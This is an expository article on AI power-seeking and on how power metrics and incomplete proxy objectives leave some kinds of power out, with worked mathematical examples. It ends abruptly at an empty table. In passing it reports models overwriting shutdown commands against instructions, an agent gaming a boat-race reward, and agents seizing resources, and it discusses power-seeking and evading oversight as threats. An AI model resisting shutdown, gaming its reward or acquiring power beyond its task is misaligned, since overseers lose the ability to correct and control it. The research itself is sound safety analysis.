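# Misspecified power metrics for AI systems and the kinds of power they leave out

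## What a power metric is and what it can leave out

In AI safety research, power usually means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. A power metric is a rule that assigns a number to the power of an agent or a person in a given situation. Researchers want such numbers because many of them worry that advanced AI systems will gain power at people's expense, and a limit on power is hard to enforce without a way to measure it. But any metric that someone can compute in practice omits some kinds of power. For example, a company might count the money and processors that an AI system controls, but not the people who do whatever it advises. If the company then trains the system to keep its score low, the training does not reduce the system's influence over those people and may even increase it.

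### Why many goals give a reason to gain power

Power-seeking is behaviour that gains or keeps power, but safety researchers are concerned with a narrower kind. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) uses the term for active efforts, unintended by the designers, to gain and maintain power because of problems with the system's objectives. In his example, a system that runs an electrical grid supplies one town and neglects another in certain storms. That is harmful, but it becomes power-seeking only if the system also does something like hack into extra computers to improve its calculations or resist being taken off the grid.

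The usual argument for expecting such behaviour is that power helps with almost any goal, even if the goal has nothing to do with power. A machine can't fetch coffee, make paperclips or look for a cure for cancer if it has been switched off, and it will tend to do better at any of these with more resources and information. The idea that different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones is called instrumental convergence. In a simple case, OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The rewards depended only on who saw whom, yet the agents learned to seize the blocks and ramps and lock them in place.

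Carlsmith builds a six-step argument on this idea. The first three steps are that by 2070 it will be feasible to build AI systems that plan and that understand what power over people would get them, that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that it will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. The last three are that some deployed systems will seek power with very damaging results, that the damage will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance of all six being true at about 5 percent in 2021 and at more than 10 percent a year later.

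David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that defenders of the argument have not shown enough. Even if power would help an agent reach its goals, it does not follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone to a catastrophic degree. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that no notion of power with this property ranks all of an agent's options. Some pairs of options cannot be compared without knowing the agent's goals. A metric that assigns each option a single number ranks them all anyway, so its ranking of those pairs has to come from the designer's assumptions about which goals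 count.

### States, rewards and values

Most of the formal measures borrow their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Suppose a cleaning robot stands in a hall with two doors, one to a kitchen and one to a study. There are four possible situations, or states: in the hall, in the kitchen, in the study, or switched off. The robot's actions are the moves it can make in each state. From the hall, it can enter either room or switch itself off. The doors lock behind it, and in the other three states it can only remain in that state.

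A reward function gives each state a number, here 1 for every time step in the kitchen and 0 for any other state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away is worth 0.9 of the same reward now, and a reward two steps away is worth 0.81 of it. The value function gives the total discounted reward that a policy will collect from each state onward. Under the best policy, the kitchen has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the hall has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the study and the off state have a value of 0.

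Now suppose the goal rewards being in the study instead of the kitchen. The hall is still worth 9, but the two rooms swap values. Averaged over both goals, the hall scores 9, each room 5, and the off state 0. The hall is not the best place for either goal alone, but it is the best place for a robot that may be given either. Alexander Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, formally defines power-seeking and shows that optimal policies tend to seek power. His measure, POWER, is in essence this kind of average over many reward functions. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that a system that cannot act, like the robot in the off state, has no power under nearly any definition, so a power-seeking system will avoid shutdown.

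The example also shows how easily a metric can leave out a kind of power. A robot that could talk a passer-by into unlocking the kitchen door would have more power than one that could not. No metric computed on these four states can reflect that difference, because the states don't include a passer-by.

### Three uses of a power metric

Some researchers use a metric only to report how much power a system has or tries to get. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven language models control of a Linux computer for a total of 2,800 tasks and looked for actions that went beyond what the tasks required. After correcting for errors by their automated judges, they estimated power-seeking rates of between 0 and about 5 percent per model. The judges checked for self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, modification of the environment and concealment. They did not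 check for influence over people, although deceptive messages counted as concealment. The low rates are therefore evidence about five kinds of behaviour in one kind of setting, not about power-seeking in general.

A metric can also serve as a power penalty, a term in the system's objective that lowers its score as its measured power rises. Turner's attainable utility preservation is a similar method that penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue a set of other goals. Turner tested it in small grid worlds and in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, and found that the agents acted cautiously and kept options open.

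The remaining use reverses the aim by rewarding a system for increasing people's power. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) define a person's power in terms of their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. Their objective adds this power up over people and over time, with extra weight on people who have little. The system does not need to know anyone's actual goals. Heitzig and Potham say they do not try to capture every aspect of human power, only those they believe a robot can reliably infer from its model of the world.

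An omission in a power metric misleads readers when the metric is used in a report, but it becomes part of the objective the system optimises when the metric is used as a penalty or reward. These uses can overlap, because developers who keep choosing whichever model scores best on a benchmark are optimising against a metric that its makers meant only for reporting.

### Kinds of power

Carlsmith lists well over a dozen forms that unintended power-seeking could take, from hacking to weakening human institutions. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a study of language models' preferences and values, includes several concrete gains in power among its survey items. The table sorts examples from these works and from *SysAdmin* into eight kinds and lists what a metric might count for each.

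| Kind of power | Example of a gain | What a metric could count |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Funds diverted to buy cloud computing | Sums held or spent |
| Computing resources | Control over 100,000 high-end graphics processors instead of 100 | Processors, or hours of use |
| Physical force | A force of 100 soldiers to protect the system's data centre | People or machines under command |
| Access to systems | Unmonitored use of the internet and a command terminal | Permissions held |
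| Information | Data collected beyond what a task needs | Volume of data, a poor guide to its worth |
| Social influence | People's growing reliance on the system; manipulation of public debate | No obvious unit |
| Coordination with other agents | Illicit cooperation with other AI systems | Messages exchanged, if anyone can see them |
| Control over one's own correction | Stopping a shutdown or a change to the system's values | Behaviour in staged shutdown tests |

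A power metric built from whatever is easy to count, such as money or processors, will tend to leave out influence, which has no standard unit. A system can also convert one kind of power into another. It can buy processors with money, or ask people who trust it for money. A limit on one kind of power therefore works only as long as the system can't use another kind to get around it.

One could argue that control over correction is the only kind of power that needs watching. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* argues that a system which gains power in other ways but does not resist shutdown would probably do limited damage, since people would switch it off as soon as they noticed. This assumes that people would notice, but reliance on a system can build up slowly without setting off any alarm. The people who would have to order the shutdown may also be among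 those who rely on it.

Shutdown tests also measure less than their results may suggest. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of experiments on AI "scheming", describes refusal to shut down as one proxy for power-seeking. It cites a report in which models working through maths problems sometimes overwrote a shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. This finding covers one behaviour in one set-up and provides little evidence about the other rows of the table.

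### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of what they really want. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the examples of test scores for education, step counts for health, and gross domestic product for welfare. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In Neth's illustration, a university department tries to maximise its number of publications. Research improves at first. Then the staff, who have limited time, begin to send journals variations on the same paper, and the number of publications keeps rising while the research gets worse. AI systems do similar things. Carlsmith mentions one that was rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat race course and learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

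Neth distinguishes several ways a proxy can differ from its target, all of which can occur in power metrics. A proxy may depend on only some of the features that matter, as when a metric counts processors but not influence. It may include the right features but combine them too simply, for example by weighting all kinds of power equally when one is far more dangerous than another. Or it may track something else that only tends to accompany the target, as refusal to shut down may accompany other kinds of power-seeking. Omission is the most basic of these faults because no choice of weights can fix it.

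In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), which Neth quotes, Stuart Russell considers a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system, he writes, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. This happens because the system will give up any amount of an omitted variable for the slightest gain in its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later proved a version of this claim in which every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

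A power metric can lead an AI system to push the kind of power it omits to either a high or a low extreme. Suppose a task requires ten units of power, which the system can draw from money or from influence over people, and a penalty counts only money. The best plan then uses no money and ten units of influence. If more influence would get the task done better, the objective doesn't stop the system at ten, and its influence rises as far as the world allows. Under an objective that rewards human power, the omitted kind tends to fall. If the metric counts people's savings but not their understanding of their own affairs, a system with ten hours to spend on someone will put all ten into the savings. If savings grow fastest when the person stops making decisions, the system will take over those decisions.

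Neither outcome is certain, and Russell says only "often." For example, if a system can gain influence only by paying for advertising, a penalty on money also limits its influence. The omitted kind of power reaches an extreme when the system can trade it against the counted kinds or gain it without them.

### The power-aversion programme of 2022

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed restraining AI power as a field of study in its own right. They call it power aversion, and its aim is to give models an incentive to avoid power, or at least to avoid more of it than they need. They suggest that some models could judge how much power other agents hold and apply a penalty accordingly. Before an agent starts a task, other models could predict which types of power the task requires and how much of each. They also hope for models with an intrinsic aversion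 to power. For the types of power, they refer to French and Raven's *The bases of social power* (1959), so they were not thinking only of hardware.

Thomas Woodside and Hendrycks covered the same topic in a series of posts on Pragmatic AI Safety. They reported that they were working on power penalties, power limits, and ways to classify and estimate the power of models. They rated the problem as highly important, moderately tractable, and highly neglected, with only a handful of people working on it. Apart from some research on power-seeking and resistance to shutdown, they knew of no other attempts at power aversion. That understates Turner's work, since Turner's thesis of the same year offers a method for building agents that do not seek power on their own initiative.

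Woodside and Hendrycks also list criticisms they don't necessarily endorse. One is that power-averse models would be less valuable commercially and especially in war, and it is hard to see which army would want them unless states had agreed on limits. A broader criticism is that nothing can overcome the instrumental drive for power, so all such efforts must fail. This assumes the strong form of instrumental convergence that Thorstad thinks nobody has established. The low rates in *SysAdmin* don't support it either, at least for the models and behaviours tested there.

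Neither criticism is about measurement. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that strong systems could over-optimise faulty objectives, but they treat this as a separate hazard and assign it to other lines of research. But a power penalty also relies on a proxy, so the same hazard applies to it.

The programme's clearest successors are in the estimation of power. In 2023 Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games. Azarm and colleagues credit them with the definition used in *SysAdmin*, which covers attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the assigned task needs. The comparison with what the task needs keeps the 2022 standard of necessity. Hendrycks and Mazeika had also hoped that power-averse systems would have an incentive to keep humans in control. Heitzig and Potham pursue a similar end by instead having the system try to increase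 human power.

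## Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of an incomplete objective

Hendrycks and Mazeika left the over-optimisation of faulty objectives to other lines of research, and one result from that research deals directly with omissions. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, first presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when it is harmful to optimise an objective that leaves out some of the things people care about. The paper is about objectives in general and does not discuss power metrics, but a metric that omits some kinds of power is incomplete in the same sense.

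Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the designer and the AI system as a principal and an agent, the economic terms for two parties where the second acts on behalf of the first and may have different aims. Contracts between people are usually incomplete because people make drafting mistakes and extra clauses cost money to write and enforce. Objectives for AI systems tend to be incomplete for similar reasons. Designers overlook things, some sources of value are hard to measure, and engineering is expensive. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the objective is incomplete and study how much this harms the designer.

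### The parts of the model

The model describes the state of the world by L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. In a state s, attribute i has the value sᵢ. True utility, U(s), is a single number for how good the whole state is for people. It is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute, so more of one attribute is always better if the others stay the same.

A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a constraint function that is also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. One can think of C(s) as the resources that the state uses minus the resources available. When C(s) = 0, all available resources are in use, so one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a lower bound, bᵢ.

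The designer gives the AI system a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The others, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call "unmentioned attributes", are the proxy's omitted dimensions. The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes. It is therefore fairly good in one respect, since it never rewards the system for lowering something people want.

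The system then changes the world continuously from an initial state. Every state along the way must be possible, and the proxy must eventually approach the highest value that any possible state allows, or rise without limit if there is no highest value. The model has no other rules about how the system moves, so the results have to hold for any method of optimising the proxy.

### A recommendation system with four attributes

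Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that recommends content to its users. The designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue (r), the quality of engagement (q), meaning whether people have meaningful interactions, the diversity of the content (d), and the well-being of the community (w). True utility is the sum of the four. The constraint r² + q² + d² + w² ≤ 100 represents the users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. Because the attributes are squared, each further unit of an attribute uses more of the 100 available units than the one before. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, and raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15.

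In the example, revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers include revenue and quality in the proxy and leave out diversity and well-being. The service starts with a chronological or random ranking, under which diversity and well-being are high.

For example, suppose that the lower bounds are all 0, that the proxy is r + q, and that the service starts at (1, 1, 7, 7). This state uses the whole resource, since 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100, and its true utility is 16. Suppose also that the system raises revenue and quality at the same pace, lowers diversity and well-being at the same pace, and keeps using the whole resource.

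| Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation raises true utility at first, because the service began with too little revenue and quality. True utility peaks at 20, the highest value of any possible state. After that, the proxy keeps rising while true utility falls, which is overoptimisation. At (7, 7, 1, 1), true utility is back to its starting value. The last step in the table adds only 0.14 to the proxy but takes nearly 1.9 off true utility. Someone who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement and could not tell where true utility peaked.

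Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own plot of the example has the same shape, with true utility rising, levelling off and then dropping. They also plotted every other pair of attributes as the proxy, and each time the system eventually left people worse off than at the start. Changing the weights doesn't help either, because no weighting of revenue and quality alone can end with true utility above 14.1. For example, if the proxy is 2r + q, the system ends at about (8.94, 4.47, 0, 0), where true utility is 13.4.

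These numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real service. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell believe that the mismatch between engagement metrics and people's values contributes to clickbait, misinformation and addiction online, but their model doesn't test that. The general shape of the curve has some experimental support. Neth cites Gao and colleagues, who in 2023 found similar curves when they optimised against a simplified reward model in reinforcement learning.

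### Why omitted attributes fall to their lower bounds

The fall of diversity and well-being to 0 is an example of the paper's Theorem 1. For any continuous, strictly increasing proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes, if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound.

The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose the system has reached the highest possible proxy score while some omitted attribute, say diversity, is still above its lower bound. Lowering diversity slightly would free some of the resource, because C is strictly increasing. Because C is continuous, the freed resource would allow a small increase in revenue. The proxy depends on revenue but not on diversity, so its score would rise. This contradicts the assumption that the score was already the highest possible, so diversity must be at its lower bound. The same reasoning applies to every other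 omitted attribute.

The argument holds even if giving up a unit of diversity yields only a millionth of a unit of revenue. In the model, the result that Russell said happens "often" happens whenever the system converges, because all the attributes draw on one shared resource and the system can turn any omitted attribute into more of any counted one.

The proof doesn't use true utility, and Neth notes that the theorem doesn't even require true utility to increase in every attribute. The theorem describes where the omitted attributes end up, not whether that is harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". If a unit of the resource always did more good when spent on revenue than on diversity, the best possible state would also have no diversity, and a proxy that ignored diversity would lead to it.

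Theorem 1 also does not cover optimisation that never settles on a final state, which may happen if a proxy can rise without limit. Guaranteeing harm requires a further condition that connects true utility to the constraint.

### When a loss is certain

The paper's Theorem 2 gives that condition, using the following definition. For a given level of true utility u, optimisation is u-costly if fully optimising the proxy is sure to bring true utility down to u or lower, whatever path the system takes. More exactly, if the proxy converges to its highest value, the limit of true utility must be at most u. If the proxy only keeps coming back towards its highest value, the lower limit of true utility must be at most u, so true utility has to keep dropping to about u or below, even if it recovers in between. In the table, true utility ends at 14.1, so optimising revenue and quality is 15-costly but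 not 10-costly.

Theorem 2 is an equivalence between two statements:

- For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
- For every number u, every continuous, strictly increasing proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever bₖ < B.

The set in the first statement contains every state that the resources allow and that people value at u or more, even if the state falls below the lower bounds. A set of points in ordinary space is compact if it is closed, which means that it includes its own edge, and bounded, which means that it fits inside some large enough box. A disc with its rim is compact, but a disc without its rim isn't closed, and an endless strip isn't bounded. Since U and C are continuous, the set in the theorem is always closed, so it is compact if it is bounded.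 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell loosely describe this condition as meaning that a world pushed far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable.

This fails in some simple cases. Suppose there are only two attributes, revenue and diversity, that true utility is r + d, and that the constraint is r + d ≤ 20. The system can raise revenue to 1,000,020 and lower diversity to −1,000,000, and true utility is still 20. The set of states with a true utility of at least 10 is unbounded, so it is not compact. A system that optimises revenue here does no harm however far it goes, because each unit of revenue is worth as much as the unit of diversity it replaces.

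But if the set is compact, the exchange argument can show that harm follows. A state is acceptable if it is possible and has a true utility of at least u. A continuous function has a highest value on a compact set, so one of the acceptable states has the highest proxy score among them. Lowering an omitted attribute a little from that state and using the freed resource to raise a counted one gives another possible state with a higher proxy score. This new state can't be acceptable, because no acceptable state scores higher than the one just left, so its true utility must be below u. The system is moving toward the highest possible proxy score, so its score will eventually exceed that of every acceptable state. If the score settles there, true utility stays below u from then on.

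This proof works only if the omitted attribute has room to fall, which is why the theorem mentions the lower bound. Since the acceptable states fit inside a box, the omitted attribute never falls below a certain level in any of them. If the lower bound is beneath that level, the exchange is always possible. If the bound is higher, the omitted attribute may already be at the bound in an acceptable state, and the system may stop there.

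To see the difference in the recommendation example, suppose the proxy now includes revenue, quality and diversity and omits only well-being. With a lower bound of 0, the system ends with about 5.77 of each counted attribute and no well-being. True utility is then 17.3, higher than the 16 it started with. Now let well-being become negative, and suppose each unit below zero frees one more unit of the resource. (The paper's squares don't work here, because the square of a negative number is positive and the constraint would no longer be increasing.) With a lower bound of −2, true utility ends at 15.5, just below the start. With a bound of −10 it ends at 8.2, and with a bound of −100 it ends at −75.5. For any value of u, a low enough bound takes true utility below u.

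Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that an incomplete proxy can be arbitrarily costly, but in any particular world true utility stops falling when the omitted attributes reach their bounds. The paper's supplementary material, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (June 2020), presents compactness as the key criterion of the theorem. The published version adds the low bound as another criterion, and Neth later based an objection on it.

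The converse also holds. If the set is not compact for some u, then some attribute can rise or fall without limit while true utility stays at u or above. If the attribute rises, a proxy consisting of that attribute alone is a counterexample. If it falls, some proxy built from all the other attributes increases as this one decreases. In both cases there is a path along which the proxy is fully optimised and true utility keeps returning to at least u, provided the lower bounds don't block the path. Compactness is therefore needed to guarantee harm from every incomplete proxy on every path. Without it, many proxies may still be harmful.

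### Sensitivity and diminishing returns

Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look for a more familiar property that implies it. They define the sensitivity of attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The numerator is the rate at which true utility rises with the attribute, and the denominator is the rate at which the attribute uses up the resource. Sensitivity is therefore the true utility gained per unit of the resource when slightly more of it goes to this attribute, and it changes with the state.

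If the system moves a small amount of the resource from diversity to revenue, true utility changes by that amount times the sensitivity of revenue minus the sensitivity of diversity. The move therefore benefits people as long as revenue has the higher sensitivity. In the four-attribute example, one more unit of any attribute adds 1 to true utility and uses the resource at a rate of 2sᵢ, so the sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for diversity, so moving the resource raises true utility. At (5, 5, 5, 5), every attribute has a sensitivity of 0.1, and moving more of the resource no longer helps. At (7, 7, 1, 1), the sensitivity is about 0.07 for revenue and 0.5 for diversity, so a further small move loses seven times as much true utility from diversity as it gains from revenue. As diversity approaches 0, its sensitivity grows without limit, which explains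 the steep drop at the end of the table.

The proxy contains no term for diversity, so it can't account for these changes and stops tracking true utility. A designer can work out that revenue matters most today and give the system a proxy to match. That proxy can be right for a while, but optimising it changes which attribute matters most.

Proposition 1 turns this into a sufficient condition for compactness. The sensitivity of each attribute must never increase as the attribute grows, and it must tend to 0. True utility and the constraint must both be additively separable, meaning each is a sum of terms, one per attribute. The rate at which each attribute uses the resource, ∂C/∂sᵢ, must never fall below some fixed positive number.

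The requirement on sensitivity is a form of diminishing returns. It can arise because each further unit of an attribute is worth less to people or because it uses more of the resource. Only the second cause applies in the recommendation example, since every unit of revenue is worth the same. To illustrate the first, suppose that every unit of an attribute uses the same amount of the resource but is worth 10 percent less than the unit before it. The fifty-first unit of revenue is then worth about half a percent of the first, while each unit of diversity the system gives up is worth more than the previous one.

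The conditions are enough because moving the world further and further in one direction eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level u. If no attribute falls, the resource runs out, because each attribute uses it at some minimum rate. At least one attribute must therefore fall to free some of the resource for the others. The attributes that rise add less and less value per unit of the resource, and eventually almost none. The attributes that fall lose at least as much value per unit as they did at the beginning. Because each unit of a falling attribute also frees at least a fixed amount of the resource, the value lost with it cannot shrink to nothing, and the losses add up without limit. Separability simplifies the argument, since a rise in revenue can't change how much diversity is worth.

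Diminishing returns are plausible for most things that people want. Separability is harder to accept, because more varied content may help people a lot when its quality is high and very little when it is low. But the conditions of Proposition 1 are sufficient, not necessary. The recommendation example breaks one of them, because a small increase in an attribute from zero uses almost none of the resource. The set is still compact, because every state that satisfies the sum-of-squares constraint lies within a distance of 10 from the origin.

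### What the model assumes

In the basic model, the designer chooses a proxy once and never changes it or switches the system off. The result depends heavily on this assumption, since a designer who stopped the recommendation system at (5, 5, 5, 5) would have gained 4 units of true utility and lost nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a system can do lasting good if people revise its proxy often enough, or if it leaves the omitted attributes unchanged.

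The theorems also concern optimisation carried to its limit. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that Russell's remark isn't obviously true if the variables in an objective only have to reach plausible values. In the recommendation example, suppose the designers ask for a proxy score of 10 and no more. Once the system has reached it, trading diversity for revenue brings no benefit, so the exchange argument no longer applies. The target still doesn't protect diversity, because the states (5, 5, 5, 5) and (5, 5, 0, 0) both meet it, with true utilities of 20 and 10, and the objective gives the system no reason to prefer either. As the post's title suggests, an objective can be dangerous without requiring as much as possible of something.

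The theorems don't establish how fast any of this happens, and Neth points out that doing so would require further assumptions about the path. Overoptimisation might take a week, or so long that nobody ever encounters it. The model also doesn't guarantee an early period of benefit. The smooth rise and fall in the table depends on the assumption that the system wastes nothing. A wasteful system could go straight from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (1.1, 1.1, 0, 0). Its proxy score would rise throughout, as required, from 2 to 2.2, while true utility fell from 16 to 2.2.

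The model also leaves out uncertainty. The system always moves the world to exactly the state it aims for. One could add uncertainty by assigning probabilities to states, as *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) does in a related model. There, an optimiser starts with a probability distribution over states and concentrates probability on the highest-scoring states as its power grows.

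The constraint also builds in a less visible assumption, that lowering any attribute always frees resources the system can use to raise any other. This follows from C being strictly increasing in every attribute, but not all real attributes behave this way. If users left the service whenever the community's well-being declined, revenue would fall too, and a system that optimised revenue would have a reason to protect well-being even though its proxy left it out. The model also assumes that people want more of every attribute, so representing an AI system's own power as a danger would require using the absence of that power as the attribute.

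Finally, the proxies in the model are wrong only because they leave attributes out. Cross and colleagues study proxies that include every attribute and increase with each one but strike the wrong balance between them. Their result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. When the set of possible states is bounded, some such proxy is guaranteed to drive expected true utility to a given level or lower if and only if a state on the frontier has a true utility at or below that level. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant, and some proxies that increase with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction lead it to sacrifice satisfaction completely for more meals.

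In the recommendation example, the state (10, 0, 0, 0) is on the frontier and has a true utility of 10. Some proxy that includes all four attributes therefore ends there, well below the 14.1 that results from leaving two of them out. A proxy that gives revenue a hundred times the weight of each other attribute ends at 10.3. Smaller errors do much less damage, and a proxy that gives revenue only twice the weight of the others ends at 18.9. Cross and colleagues prove that bad complete proxies exist but leave open how likely a designer is to end up with one. Theorem 2 is a stronger result for a narrower class, because it applies to every proxy that omits an attribute, provided that the set is compact and the attribute can fall far enough.

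## Neth's objection and the conditions for harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 1 that a system that settles on the highest score of an incomplete proxy leaves every omitted attribute at its lower bound. Neth accepts the theorem but disputes their account of when this outcome is bad for people. He calls the bad outcome "proxy failure", a term from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, which describes the same pattern in fields from governance to evolution. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tie harm to compactness, the condition that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Neth argues that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another, and proposes two other conditions.

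### Two objections to compactness

Neth's main example has two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y), each with a lower bound of 0. True utility is x + y, and a state is possible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state is about (3.32, 3.32), where true utility is 6.64. If the proxy is happiness alone, because beauty is hard to measure, the system ends with no beauty and about 4.25 units of happiness. True utility is then also about 4.25, which is lower than the initial 6 if the system started at (3, 3), but higher than the initial 4 if it started at (2, 2).

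Compactness doesn't depend on where the system starts, so it holds in both cases and can't explain why people lose in one and gain in the other. In the second case, the lower bound on beauty prevents a loss. If beauty could fall to −1, the system would end at about (4.29, −1), and true utility would fall from 4 to 3.29. Theorem 2 guarantees harm only if the bound is low enough, which it might not be in a real case.

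Still, a gain of 0.25 is poor, because the system could pass through (4, 2), where true utility is 6, on its way from (2, 2). It would then give up two units of beauty for the last quarter of a unit of happiness. True utility can therefore rise and then fall, even when it ends above its starting value. On a straight path from (2, 2) to the end state, true utility would only rise gradually from 4 to 4.25.

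The second objection is that compactness rules out every true utility function that has a floor. Suppose true utility can never fall below −100. The set of possible states with a true utility of at least −100 then contains every state the resources allow, including those below the lower bounds. That set is unbounded, because lowering an attribute never breaks the resource constraint. But a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth shows this by replacing x + y with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which maps all values to between 0 and 1 without changing their order. Compactness now fails, but the best state is still (3.32, 3.32) and the proxy still leads to (4.25, 0). Starting from (3, 3), true utility falls from 0.998 to 0.986.

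This objection partly reflects a difference in aim. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for conditions under which harm is unlimited, which is impossible if true utility has a floor. Neth asks when people end up worse off than they were, which is closer to what someone needs to know before deploying a system.

Neth also gives a case in which a proxy does no harm. A state is possible if x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Moving one unit of the resource from x to y therefore raises true utility by one. With lower bounds of 0, the system ends at (0, 5), which is the best possible state and has a true utility of 10. If x can fall to −10, the system ends at (−10, 15), where true utility is 20. Compactness fails here because states such as (−1000, 502) are possible and have a true utility of 4, and x can be arbitrarily low while true utility stays at 4.

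The lack of compactness doesn't make this world safe. If the designer chose x as the proxy, the system would end at (5, 0), with a true utility of 5. If y could also fall to −10, the system would end at (15, −10), with a true utility of −5. Compactness depends only on people's values and the resource constraint, so it is the same whether the proxy is harmless or harmful.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

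Neth's own conditions take the proxy and the lower bounds into account. Minimal Balance requires that in every best state, meaning a possible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound. If this condition holds, the system can't end in a best state (Theorem 1). It holds in the happiness example, where the best state contains 3.32 units of beauty. It fails when true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y, because the best state contains none of the omitted attribute, x.

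Neth supports Minimal Balance with an analogy to bargaining. If each attribute were a person bargaining for a share of a fixed resource, an incomplete proxy would be like a deal made without some of them. A good deal among everyone would be unlikely to leave all the people excluded from the first deal with nothing.

Minimal Balance and compactness are independent. The sigmoid example satisfies only Minimal Balance. For an example that satisfies only compactness, Neth changes the constraint to 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with true utility x + 2y and proxy y. Here x uses up so much of the limit for the utility it adds that the best state has none of it. Optimising y leads to that state and does no harm.

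But Minimal Balance guarantees only that the system does not reach the best state. It holds even for the start at (2, 2), from which people gain. Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It requires that some omitted attribute starts above its lower bound, and that every possible state with this attribute at its lower bound is worse than the start. By Theorem 1, the system ends in one of those worse states if it converges. In the happiness example, no possible state without beauty has a true utility above 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds for the start at (3, 3) and fails for the start at (2, 2), whereas compactness does not distinguish between them.

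Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, because a best state must be at least as good as the start and so must contain some of the omitted attribute. Actual Balance still allows many trades. For example, people may gain from giving up some beauty for happiness, as long as they would lose by giving up all of it. Neth connects Actual Balance with Chesterton's fence, the maxim that one shouldn't remove a fence before finding out why someone put it there.

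As stated, though, Actual Balance is stronger than necessary. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation service example, a proxy that omits diversity and well-being lowers true utility from 16 to 14.1. True utility can still reach 17.3 in a state with no well-being or in one with no diversity, so neither attribute alone satisfies the condition. People are still worse off because the system lowers both to 0. It would be enough to require that every possible state with all the omitted attributes at their lower bounds be worse than the initial state.

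The conditions also differ in how precisely people must be able to measure value. The sigmoid example shows that compactness can fail when value is rescaled, even if the order of states stays the same. Actual Balance depends only on the ranking of states, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best. Someone who doubts that freedom or beauty can have a numerical value can therefore still accept either balance condition.

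To measure how much harm a proxy does, Neth defines two kinds of proxy loss. Ideal proxy loss is the highest possible true utility minus the true utility of the state that maximizes the proxy. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the starting state minus the true utility of the same proxy-maximizing state. Minimal Balance makes the ideal loss positive, and Actual Balance makes the actual loss positive. Both definitions assume that only one state maximizes the proxy. If several do, Neth suggests using the one with the lowest true utility.

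| Case | Compactness | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
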